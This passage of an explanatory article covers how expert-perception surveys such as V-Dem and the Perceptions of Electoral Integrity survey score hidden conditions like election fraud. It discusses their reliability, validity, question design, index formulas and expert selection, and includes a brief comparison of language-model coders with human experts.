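# Expert-perception surveys as measures of hidden institutional conditions: how they work, how valid they are, and whether they could rate AI labs

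## What expert-perception surveys measure and what makes a score valid

In an expert-perception survey, specialists rate a condition of an institution or a country, and researchers combine their ratings into a score. Political scientists use the method for conditions that nobody can count directly, such as media bias, voter intimidation or bribery in public offices. Other fields also use it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is based on experts' grades for the safety practices of AI companies.

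Expert surveys can score conditions that outsiders cannot see, such as whether election officials count votes honestly. *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2025* (Garnett, James and Caal-Lam, 2025) gives Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election 25 points out of 100 for the vote count, based on answers from ten experts. Finland's February 2024 presidential election scored 96, based on six experts, and Azerbaijan's September 2024 parliamentary election scored 39, based on three. The experts agreed or disagreed with five statements, all of which they could answer without having entered a polling station. One was "Votes were counted fairly", and the others covered the security of ballot boxes, delays in announcing results, restrictions on international monitors, and restrictions on domestic monitors.

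### Why researchers ask experts

A government that rigs an election also keeps the official records of it, so those records may not reveal the rigging. According to International IDEA's *Global Election Monitor Codebook* (2025), the organisation's monitor for 2024 left out elections in twelve countries with little democratic competition, because data from such places "may be falsified, unavailable or otherwise not representative". Garnett and her co-authors publish expert scores for the 2024 elections in all of those countries except Russia.

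Other evidence of misconduct also has gaps. Norris, Frank and Martínez i Coma (2014) described them in *Measuring Electoral Integrity around the World*, which presented the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey (PEI), the source of the scores above. Court cases cover only illegal acts that come to light, so they miss lawful restrictions on voting rights. News reports may be partisan or censored. Statisticians search district results for suspicious patterns but have not agreed on which technique to trust. Ordinary voters are often no more reliable as sources, because a government can silence its critics and few people can tell how a district's boundaries decided a seat.

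Some conditions would call for judgement even if every file were open. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) gives the example of a legislature's power to investigate the executive. Anyone can check whether the legislature has that legal right, but judging how far it uses it in practice takes someone who knows the country and the concept. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) adds that countable measures tend to miss voter intimidation and self-censorship by journalists. In Turkey, an index of countable facts stayed at about the same level from 2000 to 2020, although the government violently put down protests in 2013 and made widespread arrests after the 2016 coup attempt. The guide also notes that experts can give an opinion on virtually anything. This makes the method flexible, but it also means that experts can give a score even when they have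 no way of knowing the answer.

### How the method differs from its neighbours

An opinion poll samples a population to estimate what that population thinks. An expert-perception survey uses experts' answers as evidence about something other than the experts themselves, and it has no clear population to sample. In *Constructing expert indices measuring electoral integrity*, a defence of PEI's methods, Norris concedes that researchers lack both a clear concept of an expert and a "sampling universe" of experts.

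Forecasting surveys concern future events, so researchers can check the estimates once the outcome is known. If forty people estimate in October the chance that a president will lose in November, researchers can score their estimates in December. But no one may ever establish whether last year's vote count was honest, so an expert who rates such conditions may work for decades without learning whether any of the ratings were accurate.

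Unlike most raters, observer missions send people to the scene, but they do not go everywhere and their reports are hard to compare across countries. They also contradict each other. Norris and colleagues give the example of Azerbaijan's presidential election in October 2013. Observers from the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe reported ballot-box stuffing, an opaque count and intimidation of candidates and voters, while observers from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe found "a free, fair and transparent electoral process".

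A checklist records whether something exists or has happened, and the person filling it in can often work from documents. International IDEA tags problems this way as they arise, without grading how severe or widespread they are. V-Dem has staff code factual items from existing datasets and secondary literature, and has experts rate how institutions behave in practice.

### The main surveys

V-Dem has the widest coverage. Its data span 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025 and involve over 4,200 scholars and other experts, who rate matters such as censorship, election fraud and the independence of courts (V-Dem, *Democracy Report 2026*). About 85 per cent of the experts are academics (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, *V-Dem Methodology v16*, 2026). The project began recruiting experts in 2012 and aims for at least five per item in each country and year.

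PEI rates individual elections. About a month after each national election, the Electoral Integrity Project asks political scientists to complete a questionnaire on it. The project has done this since July 2012, and Garnett and colleagues report 5,605 completed questionnaires on 643 elections in 170 countries. The answers are used to calculate an overall score for each election and separate scores for eleven stages of it, from the electoral laws to the conduct of the electoral authorities.

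The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International has published the Corruption Perceptions Index since 1995. It compiles the index by rescaling and averaging ratings of public-sector corruption that other organisations have collected from country analysts and business people, rather than surveying experts itself. One source, the Bertelsmann foundation, asks experts how far officeholders who abuse their positions are prosecuted or penalised, and how successfully the government contains corruption. Transparency International describes Bertelsmann's score for a country as the average of the two answers, on a scale from 1 to 10.

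In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, specialists on party politics place European parties on scales that run, for example, from left to right or from opposing European integration to supporting it. Political scientists associated with the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill have run the survey every few years since 1999. The hidden condition is a party's real position, which may differ from the one in its manifesto.

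Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, has surveyed colleagues at US universities since 2017. Respondents rate how well American democracy is working overall and on separate principles. The group also asks the public many of the same questions.

### Error, reliability and validity

Researchers call the real state of affairs behind a score the latent condition: nobody can observe it directly, and the ratings are imperfect signs of it. For a vote count it is how honestly the officials counted. One can write a single rating as a sum:

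rating = latent condition + shared error + individual error

Individual error differs from rater to rater, and it is random when it follows no pattern. For example, one expert on Venezuela may read a statement strictly, another may read it generously, and a third may answer in a hurry. Averaging the ratings partly cancels these errors. If the errors are independent, their typical size in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so the average of sixteen raters has half as much random error as the average of four.

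Panel size therefore matters. PEI received 375 completed questionnaires on the 57 elections it added for 2024, an average of between six and seven per election. When a panel has only three raters, losing one can change the score even if nothing in the country has changed. V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* describe such shifts, which most likely result from experts dropping out, and advise against using V-Dem estimates based on three or fewer ratings. Applying that standard to PEI would exclude seven of the eleven elections that PEI scored but International IDEA left out, including those in Azerbaijan and Belarus.

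Bias is consistent error in one direction. Norris found that domestic experts, and experts who reported greater familiarity with an election, rated it significantly more favourably than others did. People close to an election may excuse too much, or outsiders may assume the worst. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right, but a panel with more domestic members will tend to give the same election a higher score.

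Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same case agree. If ten experts on Venezuela answer separately and their answers lie close together, the ratings are reliable. Norris and colleagues called consistency among experts "internal reliability", and Norris later called much the same thing "internal validity". When an expert skips a statement, PEI's researchers can fill the gap with a mean, and Garnett and colleagues warn that this may inflate agreement.

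Validity is how well a score reflects the condition it is said to measure. Researchers gather evidence for it in several ways.

Content validity is the extent to which a survey's items, its individual questions or statements, cover the whole condition and nothing outside it. PEI's results stage shows how this can go wrong. Turkmenistan's parliamentary election of March 2023 has 79 points for that stage, more than the 72 of the American presidential election of 2024, although Turkmenistan has 2 points for its electoral authorities and 0 for its electoral laws. This is probably because an election loses points if parties challenged the result or if people protested, peacefully or violently, so a country can score well because protest is dangerous there. Someone who read the 79 as a sign of a trustworthy result would be badly misled, even if all four experts had described events accurately.

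Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same condition. Norris reports that PEI's index correlates at 0.76 with a combined Freedom House and Polity measure of democracy and at 0.82 with V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact step. These correlations are evidence that PEI measures something related to democracy, but democracy is broader than the integrity of an election. Norris also counts Freedom House and Polity among the measures that depend on expert judgement, so part of the agreement may arise because both sets of experts are influenced by a country's reputation. Comparing scores with countable facts avoids that problem but raises another, because expert ratings and countable facts have diverged in the dispute over democratic decline.

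Researchers test criterion validity by comparing scores with a direct record of the condition. Seven experts' ratings of the vote count in Bulgaria's October 2024 parliamentary election average 53 points. In February 2025 the Constitutional Court ordered the election commission to recalculate the results from partial recount data. A recount is a record of what happened to the ballots, and the Electoral Integrity Project had sent out its questionnaire before the court's order. Researchers can't tell from one recount whether 53 was the right score, but with recounts from thirty elections they could check whether scores for the count were lower where officials had miscounted more. Such records are scarce, which is a large part of why researchers survey experts.

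High reliability does not make up for poor validity. Suppose a vote count deserves 40 points out of 100, but five experts abroad all rely on the same misleading news agency and give it 69, 70, 71, 72 and 73. Their ratings differ by at most four points, yet the average of 71 is 31 points too high. Adding fifty more readers of the same agency would make that average look more certain without making it more accurate. Something similar happened in Azerbaijan in 2013, when two observer missions each reached a collective verdict and the verdicts could not both have been right. Baron and colleagues make the same point about expert raters, noting that it is hard to know whether biased media narratives have influenced them.

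A published margin of error does not solve this problem, because it widens when raters disagree but not when they all make the same error. For the United States in 2025, for example, V-Dem gives a best estimate of 0.57 on its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, with a range from 0.51 to 0.62.

### From condition to score

Every score is produced and used in the same sequence. Evidence about the condition reaches a rater, who makes a judgement and chooses an answer category. The answers are then combined into a score, which someone uses.

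In an election, the chain starts with what officials do to the ballots, and some evidence of this gets out through monitors, party agents, journalists and private conversations. Coppedge and colleagues argue that a regime cannot disguise the existence of an election, and that features which favour the incumbent "are difficult to obscure completely". Their argument is more convincing for a ban on an opposition candidate than for vote counting behind closed doors. The time between an election and its rating also matters. PEI's raters answer while their memories are fresh, whereas V-Dem collects ratings for years as far back as 1900, and Norris doubts that anyone can rate elections over such a long period with any accuracy.

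The rater then weighs the evidence against an idea of what a fair count would be. Raters usually don't record this step. The political scientist Seraphine Maerz points out that V-Dem's coders don't record the factual basis for their scores, so a reader who doubts a rating cannot check how the coder reached it. Next the rater chooses an answer category, and two people with the same view of a count may choose "disagree" and "strongly disagree". PEI's researchers take a simple average of the coded answers, while V-Dem uses a statistical model that gives more weight to raters it estimates to be more reliable.

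A score that is sound up to this point can still be used to support a conclusion it doesn't justify. After the American elections of November 2016, the Electoral Integrity Project rated the conduct of elections in each state. Andrew Reynolds, a political scientist whom the project had consulted on PEI's design, then published a commentary titled "North Carolina is no longer classified as a democracy", and dozens of news articles repeated the story. In her reply to criticism of the survey, Norris stressed that electoral integrity, as the project defines it, is "far from equivalent to standard notions of liberal democracy". The experts had rated how North Carolina ran an election, and judging whether the state was a democracy required evidence about much else.

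## Writing the questions and the answer scales

The conclusions a score can support depend first on what the experts rated. Concepts such as "democracy" and "electoral integrity" are too broad to rate in one answer, so researchers break each into parts, and each part into items that an expert can answer one at a time.

V-Dem's researchers started from political theory. Coppedge and colleagues distinguish seven principles of democracy. Under the electoral principle, for example, rulers answer to citizens through periodic elections, and under the liberal principle, laws and courts limit what rulers can do. V-Dem has a full index for five of the seven. The team found no defensible way to measure the other two, which concern majority rule and regard for political minorities. The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association,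 and freedom of expression. The clean-elections component is built from eight items, which cover the election authority's independence, its resources, the voter register, vote buying, other irregularities, intimidation by the government, violence by anyone else, and whether the election was free and fair overall.

PEI's researchers based their standard on international conventions on elections and divided the subject into the stages of an election. The Electoral Integrity Project's *The Perceptions of Electoral Integrity questionnaire* lists 49 core items in eleven groups, or dimensions, which range from three items (electoral laws) to eight (the voting process). Norris explains that news coverage of fraud concentrates on the last stages of voting, although a failure at any earlier stage can spoil an election.

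### Statements to agree or disagree with

Each PEI item is a statement, which the expert rates on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or marks "don't know" or "not applicable". Some statements are favourable to the election and others unfavourable, which limits the bias from raters who tend to agree with whatever they read. The survey takes about ten minutes.

Many of the statements require experts to make a value judgment. To rate "Votes were counted fairly", an expert needs an idea of fairness as well as knowledge of the count. The media bias item, "TV news favored the governing party", also requires a judgment about fairness. "Some voters were threatened with violence at the polls" is a factual claim, but few experts could check it. Other items, such as "Postal ballots were available", are facts that anyone can look up. A five-point scale suits these items badly,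 because it is unclear what an expert would mean by agreeing, but not strongly, that postal ballots were available.

The word "some" causes a different problem. "Some fraudulent votes were cast" is probably true of almost every large election, including very clean ones. One expert may therefore strongly agree because a few cases came to court, while another strongly agrees only if the fraud was large enough that it could have changed the result. The first expert is expressing certainty and the second severity, but both answers are recorded as the same number. In 2017, when PEI was in the news, a commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog complained that raters had no way to show how severe a problem was.

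### Described levels

V-Dem's researchers write a description for every answer category. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, illustrate the format with the question "Is there freedom from political killings?" A note restricts it to cases in which the state, or people acting for it, kill political opponents to be rid of them and bypass the courts. The rater then picks a level from 0 to 4. In paraphrase, the levels are:

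| Level | Respect for this freedom | Frequency of killings | Role of top leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Systematic | Typically incite and approve them |
| 1 | Weak | Frequent | Do not actively work to prevent them |
| 2 | Partial | Occasional | Typically do not incite or approve them |
| 3 | Mostly respected | A few isolated cases | Do not incite or approve them |
| 4 | Full | None | Not applicable |

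These descriptions give raters more common ground than "agree" does. An expert who chooses level 2 makes a claim about how often the state kills opponents and who is behind the killings, and a colleague can dispute either part. However, each level specifies both parts, and a country may not fit the same level on both. If a president orders one murder a year, the country belongs at level 3 by frequency and level 0 by the role of its leader, and the rater has to decide which matters more.

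Raters may also interpret the wording differently. Pemstein and colleagues point out that one rater's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". Even at the top level, two raters who both know of no killings may disagree about whether the authorities fully respect the freedom. Five raters who all choose level 3 may therefore hold different views of the country. V-Dem uses a statistical model to try to estimate where each rater draws the line between levels.

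Numbers in the answer options can leave less room for interpretation. V-Dem's March 2025 codebook puts a voter register at the top level if its flaws affected less than 1 per cent of voters, and at the next level if it may have disenfranchised less than 10 per cent. Level 2 is for cases in which the effect is unclear. Level 1 is for registers that could have disenfranchised 20 per cent or more, or whose flaws could have significantly affected the outcome through double-voting and impersonation. A register that certainly shut out 15 per cent of voters, without any double-voting, fits none of these descriptions.

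Level 2 of that item also mixes two kinds of answer. V-Dem labels it "Uncertain", and it labels the middle level for the election authority's independence "Ambiguous". A rater may choose such a level because the condition is middling or because the evidence is too thin to tell, and these are very different situations when officials try to hide the condition.

V-Dem has no item on vote counting alone. The closest one asks whether there was "evidence of other intentional irregularities" or fraud, with ballot-stuffing and the misreporting of votes as examples. The top rating is for elections with no evidence of intentional irregularities, so a rater who follows the wording would give it to an election whose organisers left no trace of their fraud.

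The item on government intimidation handles concealment better. Its lowest level is for repression "so strong that the entire period was quiet", so a rater can give the worst score to an election campaign that had no visible incidents. PEI's statements about protests and challenges to the result don't allow for this, which is probably why Turkmenistan scored so well on that dimension.

V-Dem also separates facts from evaluations more strictly than PEI does. Its staff answer yes-or-no items on whether international monitors were present and whether the government denied any of them entry. PEI asks its experts whether they agree that "International election monitors were restricted". An expert may know about restrictions that no document mentions, but when the question asks for an opinion on a matter of record, the expert's general view of the government can also influence the answer.

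### Turning items into an index

PEI's researchers first recode the answers so that a higher number is always better for the election, and estimate missing answers from the answers to related items. Then they add up all 49 items and rescale the total to 100 points. Every item has the same weight, so a dimension's influence depends on how many items it has. The eight items on the voting process affect the index more than twice as much as the three on electoral laws. "Votes were counted fairly" and "Some form of internet voting was available" can each move the index by about two points, so a country that avoids internet voting because it is hard to secure presumably loses points.

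V-Dem combines items in two steps. The first is factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates a single quantity underlying items that rise and fall together. Items that follow the common pattern more closely have more influence on the result. V-Dem's codebook lists the share of each item's variation that is unrelated to the other items in its group. This share is 33 per cent for voting irregularities, 35 per cent for government intimidation, 56 per cent for vote buying and 64 per cent for violence by people outside the government. Such violence has less influence on the score for clean elections only because it is less closely related to the other items, and voters may care about it just as much. V-Dem's researchers repeat the analysis 600 times with different plausible values for the items, so that the index reflects uncertainty about the ratings.

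In the second step, they combine the components with a formula that they chose on theoretical grounds. Coppedge and colleagues set out two views of how the parts of democracy fit together. If every part is necessary, one should multiply the components, because a vote for all adults is worth little when the government bans the opposition or rigs the count. If strength in one part can make up for weakness in another, one should add them. Switzerland denied women the vote in national elections until 1971, but people without a vote could still join associations, protest and read independent newspapers, so the country was less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini. The researchers accept both arguments and give them equal weight:

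Electoral Democracy Index = ½ × (product of the five components) + ½ × (their weighted average)

In the weighted average, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression count for a quarter each. Elected officials and suffrage count for an eighth each, because a country can score well on them by having the right formal rules.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the formula. Country A scores a perfect 1 on four components but 0.1 on clean elections, because it rigs them. Country B scores a mediocre 0.75 on all five.

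| Method | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average only | 0.78 | 0.75 | A |
| Product only | 0.10 | 0.24 | B |
| V-Dem's formula | 0.44 | 0.49 | B |

With the average alone, the country with rigged elections scores as more democratic than the other. The experts' answers do not change between the rows.

Coppedge and colleagues report that their index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with versions based on other formulas. The choice of formula makes little difference to the general pattern across countries, because most countries that do well on one component do well on the others. It matters most for a country with one severe weakness, and readers often want to know about such countries.

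V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index involves a further choice of this kind. It combines the electoral index, E, with a score for legal and institutional limits on the government, L:

Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The researchers chose the exponent, 1.585, rather than estimating it from data. They wanted a hypothetical country with 0.5 for electoral democracy and a perfect 1 for the limits on government to score 0.5 overall, and 1.585 produces this result.

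### The dispute over North Carolina

In late 2016 Andrew Reynolds used PEI scores to argue that North Carolina was no longer a democracy. Over 700 political scientists had rated the November elections in the fifty states and the District of Columbia, and North Carolina scored 58 out of 100. Reynolds wrote that this placed it "alongside authoritarian states and pseudo-democracies like Cuba, Indonesia and Sierra Leone". Democracy Now!'s *After Legislative Coup, North Carolina Can No Longer Be Considered a Democracy* (2016) presented the conclusion as a finding of the Electoral Integrity Project. It listed the Republican legislature's recent decision to strip powers from the incoming Democratic governor among the project's reasons, but none of PEI's 49 core items concerns a governor's powers.

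In a blog post, Gelman (2017), of Columbia University, called the story about North Carolina bogus. Twelve states scored lower than North Carolina, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island. He also looked at the scores of some dictatorships. In the project's report on 2014, North Korea scored 65.3 and Cuba 65.6, higher than at least 27 American states in 2016. North Korea ranked 65th of 127 countries, well ahead of Bulgaria and Romania. It scored above 50 on all eleven dimensions, including 74 for the vote count, 78 for media coverage and 84 for campaign finance. North Korea was missing from the ranking in the next annual report, and Gelman's correspondent Nick Stevenson could find no explanation there.

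The items may account for part of North Korea's score. A state that allows one approved candidate per seat has no need to buy votes or misreport the count, and nobody dares to challenge the result, so an expert could truthfully give good marks on several statements. But 78 is not a sensible score for the fairness of North Korean media however the items are read, which suggests that the raters were also at fault. Gelman noted that only 6 per cent of the experts invited had replied, which would be two or three people if the project had approached the usual forty. Norris replied that the project had excluded North Korea because it had too few responses. In a comment under Gelman's post, she said there were "some problems with the experts there" and called the case highly atypical.

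Another criticism was that PEI's index adds up its items, so good marks for campaign finance can make up for a ban on opposition parties. One of Gelman's readers proposed giving a score of zero to any election that failed an essential requirement. Norris rejected giving more weight to legal bans on parties. She argued that rulers use different methods in different countries, and that most electoral autocracies now permit several parties but handicap them through gerrymandering, intimidation or control of the media. She added that any single "break in the chain" undermines an election's integrity. That is a good reason to ask about every stage, but it counts against adding up the answers, because good scores on 48 items would outweigh a failure on the remaining one.

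Gelman objected mainly to using a score of 58, along with a comparison to Cuba, to claim that North Carolina was no longer a democracy. He allowed that the ranking of the states might be reasonable, and he agreed that gerrymandering and restrictions on voting were serious problems. Norris defended the survey but not that use of its scores. She distinguished electoral integrity from liberal democracy, and stressed that Reynolds's article was not written by the project's team and that modest differences in the index are unlikely to be statistically significant. By that standard, the project's figures could not have shown that North Carolina was much worse than New York, which scored 61 according to another of Gelman's readers.

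Six days after Gelman's post, Norris (2017) continued to compare countries in *It's even worse than the news about North Carolina*, ranking American elections last among all Western democracies. Her project uses the same 49 items everywhere to make scores comparable, but the scores are comparable only if experts on different regions also use the items in the same way.

### Do the items work the same way in every region?

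A survey has measurement invariance when its items relate to the underlying condition in the same way in every group of raters. Castanho Silva and Littvay (2019) tested PEI for this in *Comparative Research is Harder Than We Thought*, using experts' answers from before 2017. They tested each of the eleven dimensions separately, first across five continents and then across PEI's nine world regions.

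They looked for two forms of invariance, which two thermometers can illustrate. The thermometers have metric invariance if both readings rise by one degree whenever the room warms by one degree. This makes changes comparable, but one thermometer may still read two degrees lower than the other at every temperature. Comparing levels requires scalar invariance, which the thermometers have only if they also give the same reading in the same room. For PEI, scalar invariance would mean that two elections of equal integrity get equal answers, whichever region's experts rate them.

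To test for this, Castanho Silva and Littvay fitted a statistical model in which the relation between the items and the underlying condition could differ between regions. They then checked how much worse the model fitted the answers when that relation had to be the same everywhere. They had already adjusted the answers for differences between raters, using short descriptions of invented elections that PEI's experts had also scored.

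None of the eleven dimensions came close to scalar invariance, so Castanho Silva and Littvay conclude that researchers cannot directly compare countries' average scores across regions on any of them. District boundaries, voter registration and electoral authorities did fairly well on the weaker, metric test. The vote count did worst. Its fit across the nine regions was 0.60, on a measure for which they treat 0.95 as the minimum for a good model. The figure was only about 0.75 even before they forced the regions to be alike, so the five statements on the count did not fit a model in which they all reflect a single condition.

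A second, more lenient method showed where the problems were. All three items on voter registration worked well across regions, and in several other dimensions the problems came from a few items or regions. Western Europe had the most items that worked differently than elsewhere. For districts with equally fair boundaries, the model predicts that an expert on Europe would answer "Boundaries were impartial" 0.21 standard deviations lower than experts elsewhere. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers typically spread.) For "Some fraudulent votes were cast", experts on Africa would answer 0.42 standard deviations lower than others judging the same election. Since PEI adds up its items, such differences can accumulate.

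These results undermine both of the comparisons that drew attention in 2017. The Americas and Western Europe are separate regions in PEI, so ranking the United States below Western European countries requires the kind of comparison that failed the test. NC Spin's *Not a full democracy*, an opinion column, quotes Reynolds as saying that North Carolina's districting was the worst the project had ever analysed anywhere in the world. The items on boundaries passed the metric test, but this claim about gerrymandering compares levels, so it has the same problem. Either comparison could still be true, but the scores alone cannot establish it.

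Castanho Silva and Littvay think experts on different regions answer in different styles, perhaps because specialists on Western Europe have their own idea of improper conduct. If so, recruiting more experts on a region would not help, because they would share the error. The adjustment with invented elections did not remove the differences either, possibly because experts in different regions also read those descriptions differently.

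Differences between the elections could also explain the failed test, because in the survey itself experts on Africa and experts on Europe rated different ones. If fraudulent voting is more common in African elections than in European elections whose voting process is equally good overall, the items would fail the test even if all the experts understood them in the same way. Norris's own argument that rulers cheat by different methods in different places makes this plausible. On this view, PEI is a tally of separate faults that need not rise and fall together, and failing the test is less damaging to it. But a tally is also limited as a basis for comparison, because two countries with 60 points may have quite different faults, and the total depends on how many items the questionnaire has for each fault.

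Castanho Silva and Littvay praise PEI for asking several questions on each dimension, which their test required. They advise users of the data to leave out items or regions that cause problems. For new surveys, they recommend piloting the questions on graduate students from many countries, who are likely to answer much as the experts would, and changing or dropping items that work differently across groups.

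## Choosing the experts and what they can know

Survey organisers have to trade knowledge against independence when they choose experts, because a score depends on both what the raters know and whether they are willing to report it. The people who know most about a hidden condition often helped to create it or depend on someone who did. Outsiders have less to fear or defend, but they also see less of the condition.

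### How V-Dem recruits its experts

V-Dem divides its items into surveys on about 15 topics, such as elections, the media and the judiciary, and recruits separately for each survey in each country. Few people are expert in more than two to four of these topics, so the project has used an average of 38 experts per country over the years. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem has considered more than 30,000 candidates and recruited over 5,000. For the first round, prominent professors from each region and more junior scholars from each country helped draw up lists, typically of 100 to 200 names per country. Candidates now come mainly through recommendations from V-Dem's team, its existing experts and their academic contacts, although the project also advertised online in many years from 2019 to 2025. Recruiting by recommendation finds people whom others in the field respect, but they may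 also know one another and share opinions.

V-Dem has five criteria for choosing among the candidates:

- **Expertise.** Candidates need a record in the topic they will rate, such as an advanced degree, publications, or a career as a respected journalist or high court judge.
- **Connection to the country.** At least three of every five experts on a survey should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem introduced this 60 per cent rule to avoid a Western or Northern bias.
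- **Seriousness.** Candidates have to explain why they want to take part, because the work is demanding and less committed people tend to give up halfway.
- **Impartiality.** V-Dem rejects people with close ties, past or present, to political parties, senior officials or politically affiliated think tanks. If it can't find impartial experts, it looks for people whose political views differ.
- **Mixed professions.** For topics such as the media and the courts, V-Dem wants practitioners as well as academics.

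These criteria can conflict. A former interior minister may know how the government fixed the last election, but would fail the test of impartiality. V-Dem waives the 60 per cent rule for a few countries where it can't find local experts who are both qualified and independent of the regime, or where taking part could put them in danger. It has to rely more on outsiders in those countries, even though those governments probably hide more than most.

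For version 16 of its data, released in March 2026, V-Dem recruited an average of 5.1 experts per survey in each country, just above its target of five. It usually recruits seven or more so it can replace people who fail to start or finish on time. In some small, little-studied countries it cannot find five, and occasionally one person has to answer the surveys on every topic.

The pay for experts is low. *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (Bush and Platas, 2025) cites a V-Dem offer of 25 dollars for completing an online survey. Coppedge and colleagues argue that greed is unlikely to distort the ratings because few people would do such arduous work for so little money. But low pay also gives busy professors little reason to spend an afternoon checking an answer they are unsure of.

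V-Dem also asks experts how confident they are in each rating, on a scale from 1 to 100, and uses the answers in its statistical model. A rater who has to choose a middle category for lack of evidence can then report low confidence, but confidence scores don't help with raters who are wrong without suspecting it.

### Where raters get their information

V-Dem gives its experts questions and answer categories but doesn't supply evidence for them to assess. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* that this makes the task harder than, for example, finding the date and place of a protest in a news report. V-Dem expects experts who cover the years before 1900 to go through historical sources, and pays them accordingly. Its other experts rely largely on what they already know.

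Bush and Platas compared how often national and foreign raters at V-Dem use eleven types of source, and found clear differences for five. National raters are more likely to use archives, official government data and direct personal experience, while foreign raters are more likely to use international news and reports from international organisations.

Each of these sources has limits when officials hide something. Personal experience is narrow. A professor who votes in the capital sees one polling station and perhaps part of one count, and hears about the others from colleagues, reporters and election observers. Official data come from the government being rated. Bush and Platas also expect foreigners to rely more on other organisations' democracy ratings. If a V-Dem rater looks up a country's Freedom House score before answering, agreement between the two scores is partly the result of copying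 and is weaker evidence that either is right.

The same problem arises within a panel, because raters who rely on the same news reports tend to repeat the same mistakes. Statisticians can express the effect as the number of fully independent raters that a panel is worth:

independent raters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, five raters are as informative as five independent raters. If r is 0.5, five are as informative as 1.7 independent raters, and fifty as just under two. For most hidden conditions nobody knows r, because measuring the raters' errors requires knowing the truth. But r is probably lower for a panel of a local judge, a local journalist and a foreign academic than for three academics who read each other's work, which is a good reason to mix professions and nationalities.

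### What makes experts agree

Martínez i Coma and van Ham, in *Can experts judge elections?*, studied the answers of more than 800 PEI experts on 66 elections, about twelve per election. They looked for problems in what the experts rated, in the experts themselves and in the political context. According to a summary of the study on the website Democratic Audit, PEI sought a balance between domestic and international experts but relied more on international ones where domestic experts were scarce, as in some developing countries.

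The experts agreed more on factual questions than on evaluative ones. Their judgments were sounder for election day than for the period before it. They disagreed more about ideologically polarised elections and about those of lower integrity.

The result for low-integrity elections is a problem for the method because readers most need reliable scores for these elections. Concealment may explain the result, since experts who each see different parts of the evidence will reach different conclusions. The scale could also explain part of it, because most experts rating a clean election choose the best answer or the one next to it, which leaves little room for disagreement.

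Agreement among experts is direct evidence only of reliability, though Martínez i Coma and van Ham treat it as evidence of validity. Experts may agree about election day because it is easier to observe, or because they all read the same observer reports.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019), in *What makes experts reliable?*, tested whether experts' backgrounds and ways of working were related to the reliability of their ratings. They picked six V-Dem items at random, including harassment of journalists, women's freedom of discussion and the autonomy of opposition parties. For each item, they estimated reliability as how closely an expert's ratings followed those of others who had rated the same cases, after adjusting for how strict each expert was.

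Most personal traits made no consistent difference. Women were about as reliable as men, and experts who lived in the country they rated were about as reliable as those who lived elsewhere. Age mattered little, as did whether the expert worked for a public university, a private one or the government. Three other traits did matter:

| Trait of the expert | Relation to reliability |
|---|---|
| Changes ratings more from case to case | Higher for all six items |
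| Reports higher confidence | Higher for five items, no clear relation for one |
| Considers Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic | Lower for four items, slightly higher for two |

An expert who gives a country the same rating for decades may have missed real changes, which may explain why experts who vary their ratings more are more reliable. The results for confidence suggest that it is worth asking experts how sure they are. The question about Sweden and North Korea is a crude test of knowledge, but some V-Dem experts failed it. A few of them may have misread the scale.

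This study also judges experts' reliability by how much they agree with the others. If four experts accept the official account of an election and a fifth has learned from a friend in the election office that it is false, the fifth will look unreliable. The study gives good evidence that V-Dem's method does not rate women or foreigners as a group as less reliable, but it can't identify the experts who are closest to the truth.

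### Crowd workers and language models

Expertise matters, even if differences among experts are hard to explain by age, gender or employer. *Experts, Coders, and Crowds* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2017) compared data from experts and trained coders with data from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. When a task required knowledge of the context and the concepts, the crowd workers' answers differed substantially from those of the other two groups. Crowd workers could also cost more than experts in surveys that cover many countries over time, and there were too few of them to repeat such a survey properly.

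Language models are much cheaper than human coders. Weidmann and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 answer 53 V-Dem items for 171 countries for 2023. They gave the models the original questions and answer categories with a short introduction and no examples. This cost less than 150 euros, whereas they estimate that human coders would cost several tens of thousands.

They then compared the models' answers with V-Dem's final scores. The correlation, averaged over countries, was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama-3.1. GPT-4o gave lower scores than the experts for about 80 per cent of countries, and Llama-3.1 gave higher scores for 97 per cent. The average gap was 0.28 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama-3.1, on scales that mostly have four or five levels. Both models came very close to V-Dem's scores for countries on which the experts agreed, and the gaps grew as the experts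 disagreed more.

Averaging the two models' scores reduced the gap to about 0.1 points because one model happened to score too low and the other too high. If both had scored too low, averaging would not have corrected the error, and a researcher without expert ratings would not know which case applied. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that language models cannot easily replace human coders.

Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the size of the gaps may be out of date. But a stronger model that answers from published text still lacks what an expert could learn privately from a friend in the election office. It has probably also been trained on many articles that cite V-Dem and Freedom House, in which case its agreement with them isn't independent confirmation. Weidmann and colleagues chose a V-Dem release that came out after the models' training data ended, but most countries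 change little from one year to the next, so earlier releases would have revealed much of the answer.

### National and foreign experts

Norris found that domestic experts rated elections more favourably than others did. Bush and Platas examined this difference in more detail, starting with Uganda, which they chose because experts are especially likely to disagree about mixed regimes. President Yoweri Museveni has governed Uganda for nearly forty years, but many members of parliament lose their seats in its multiparty elections.

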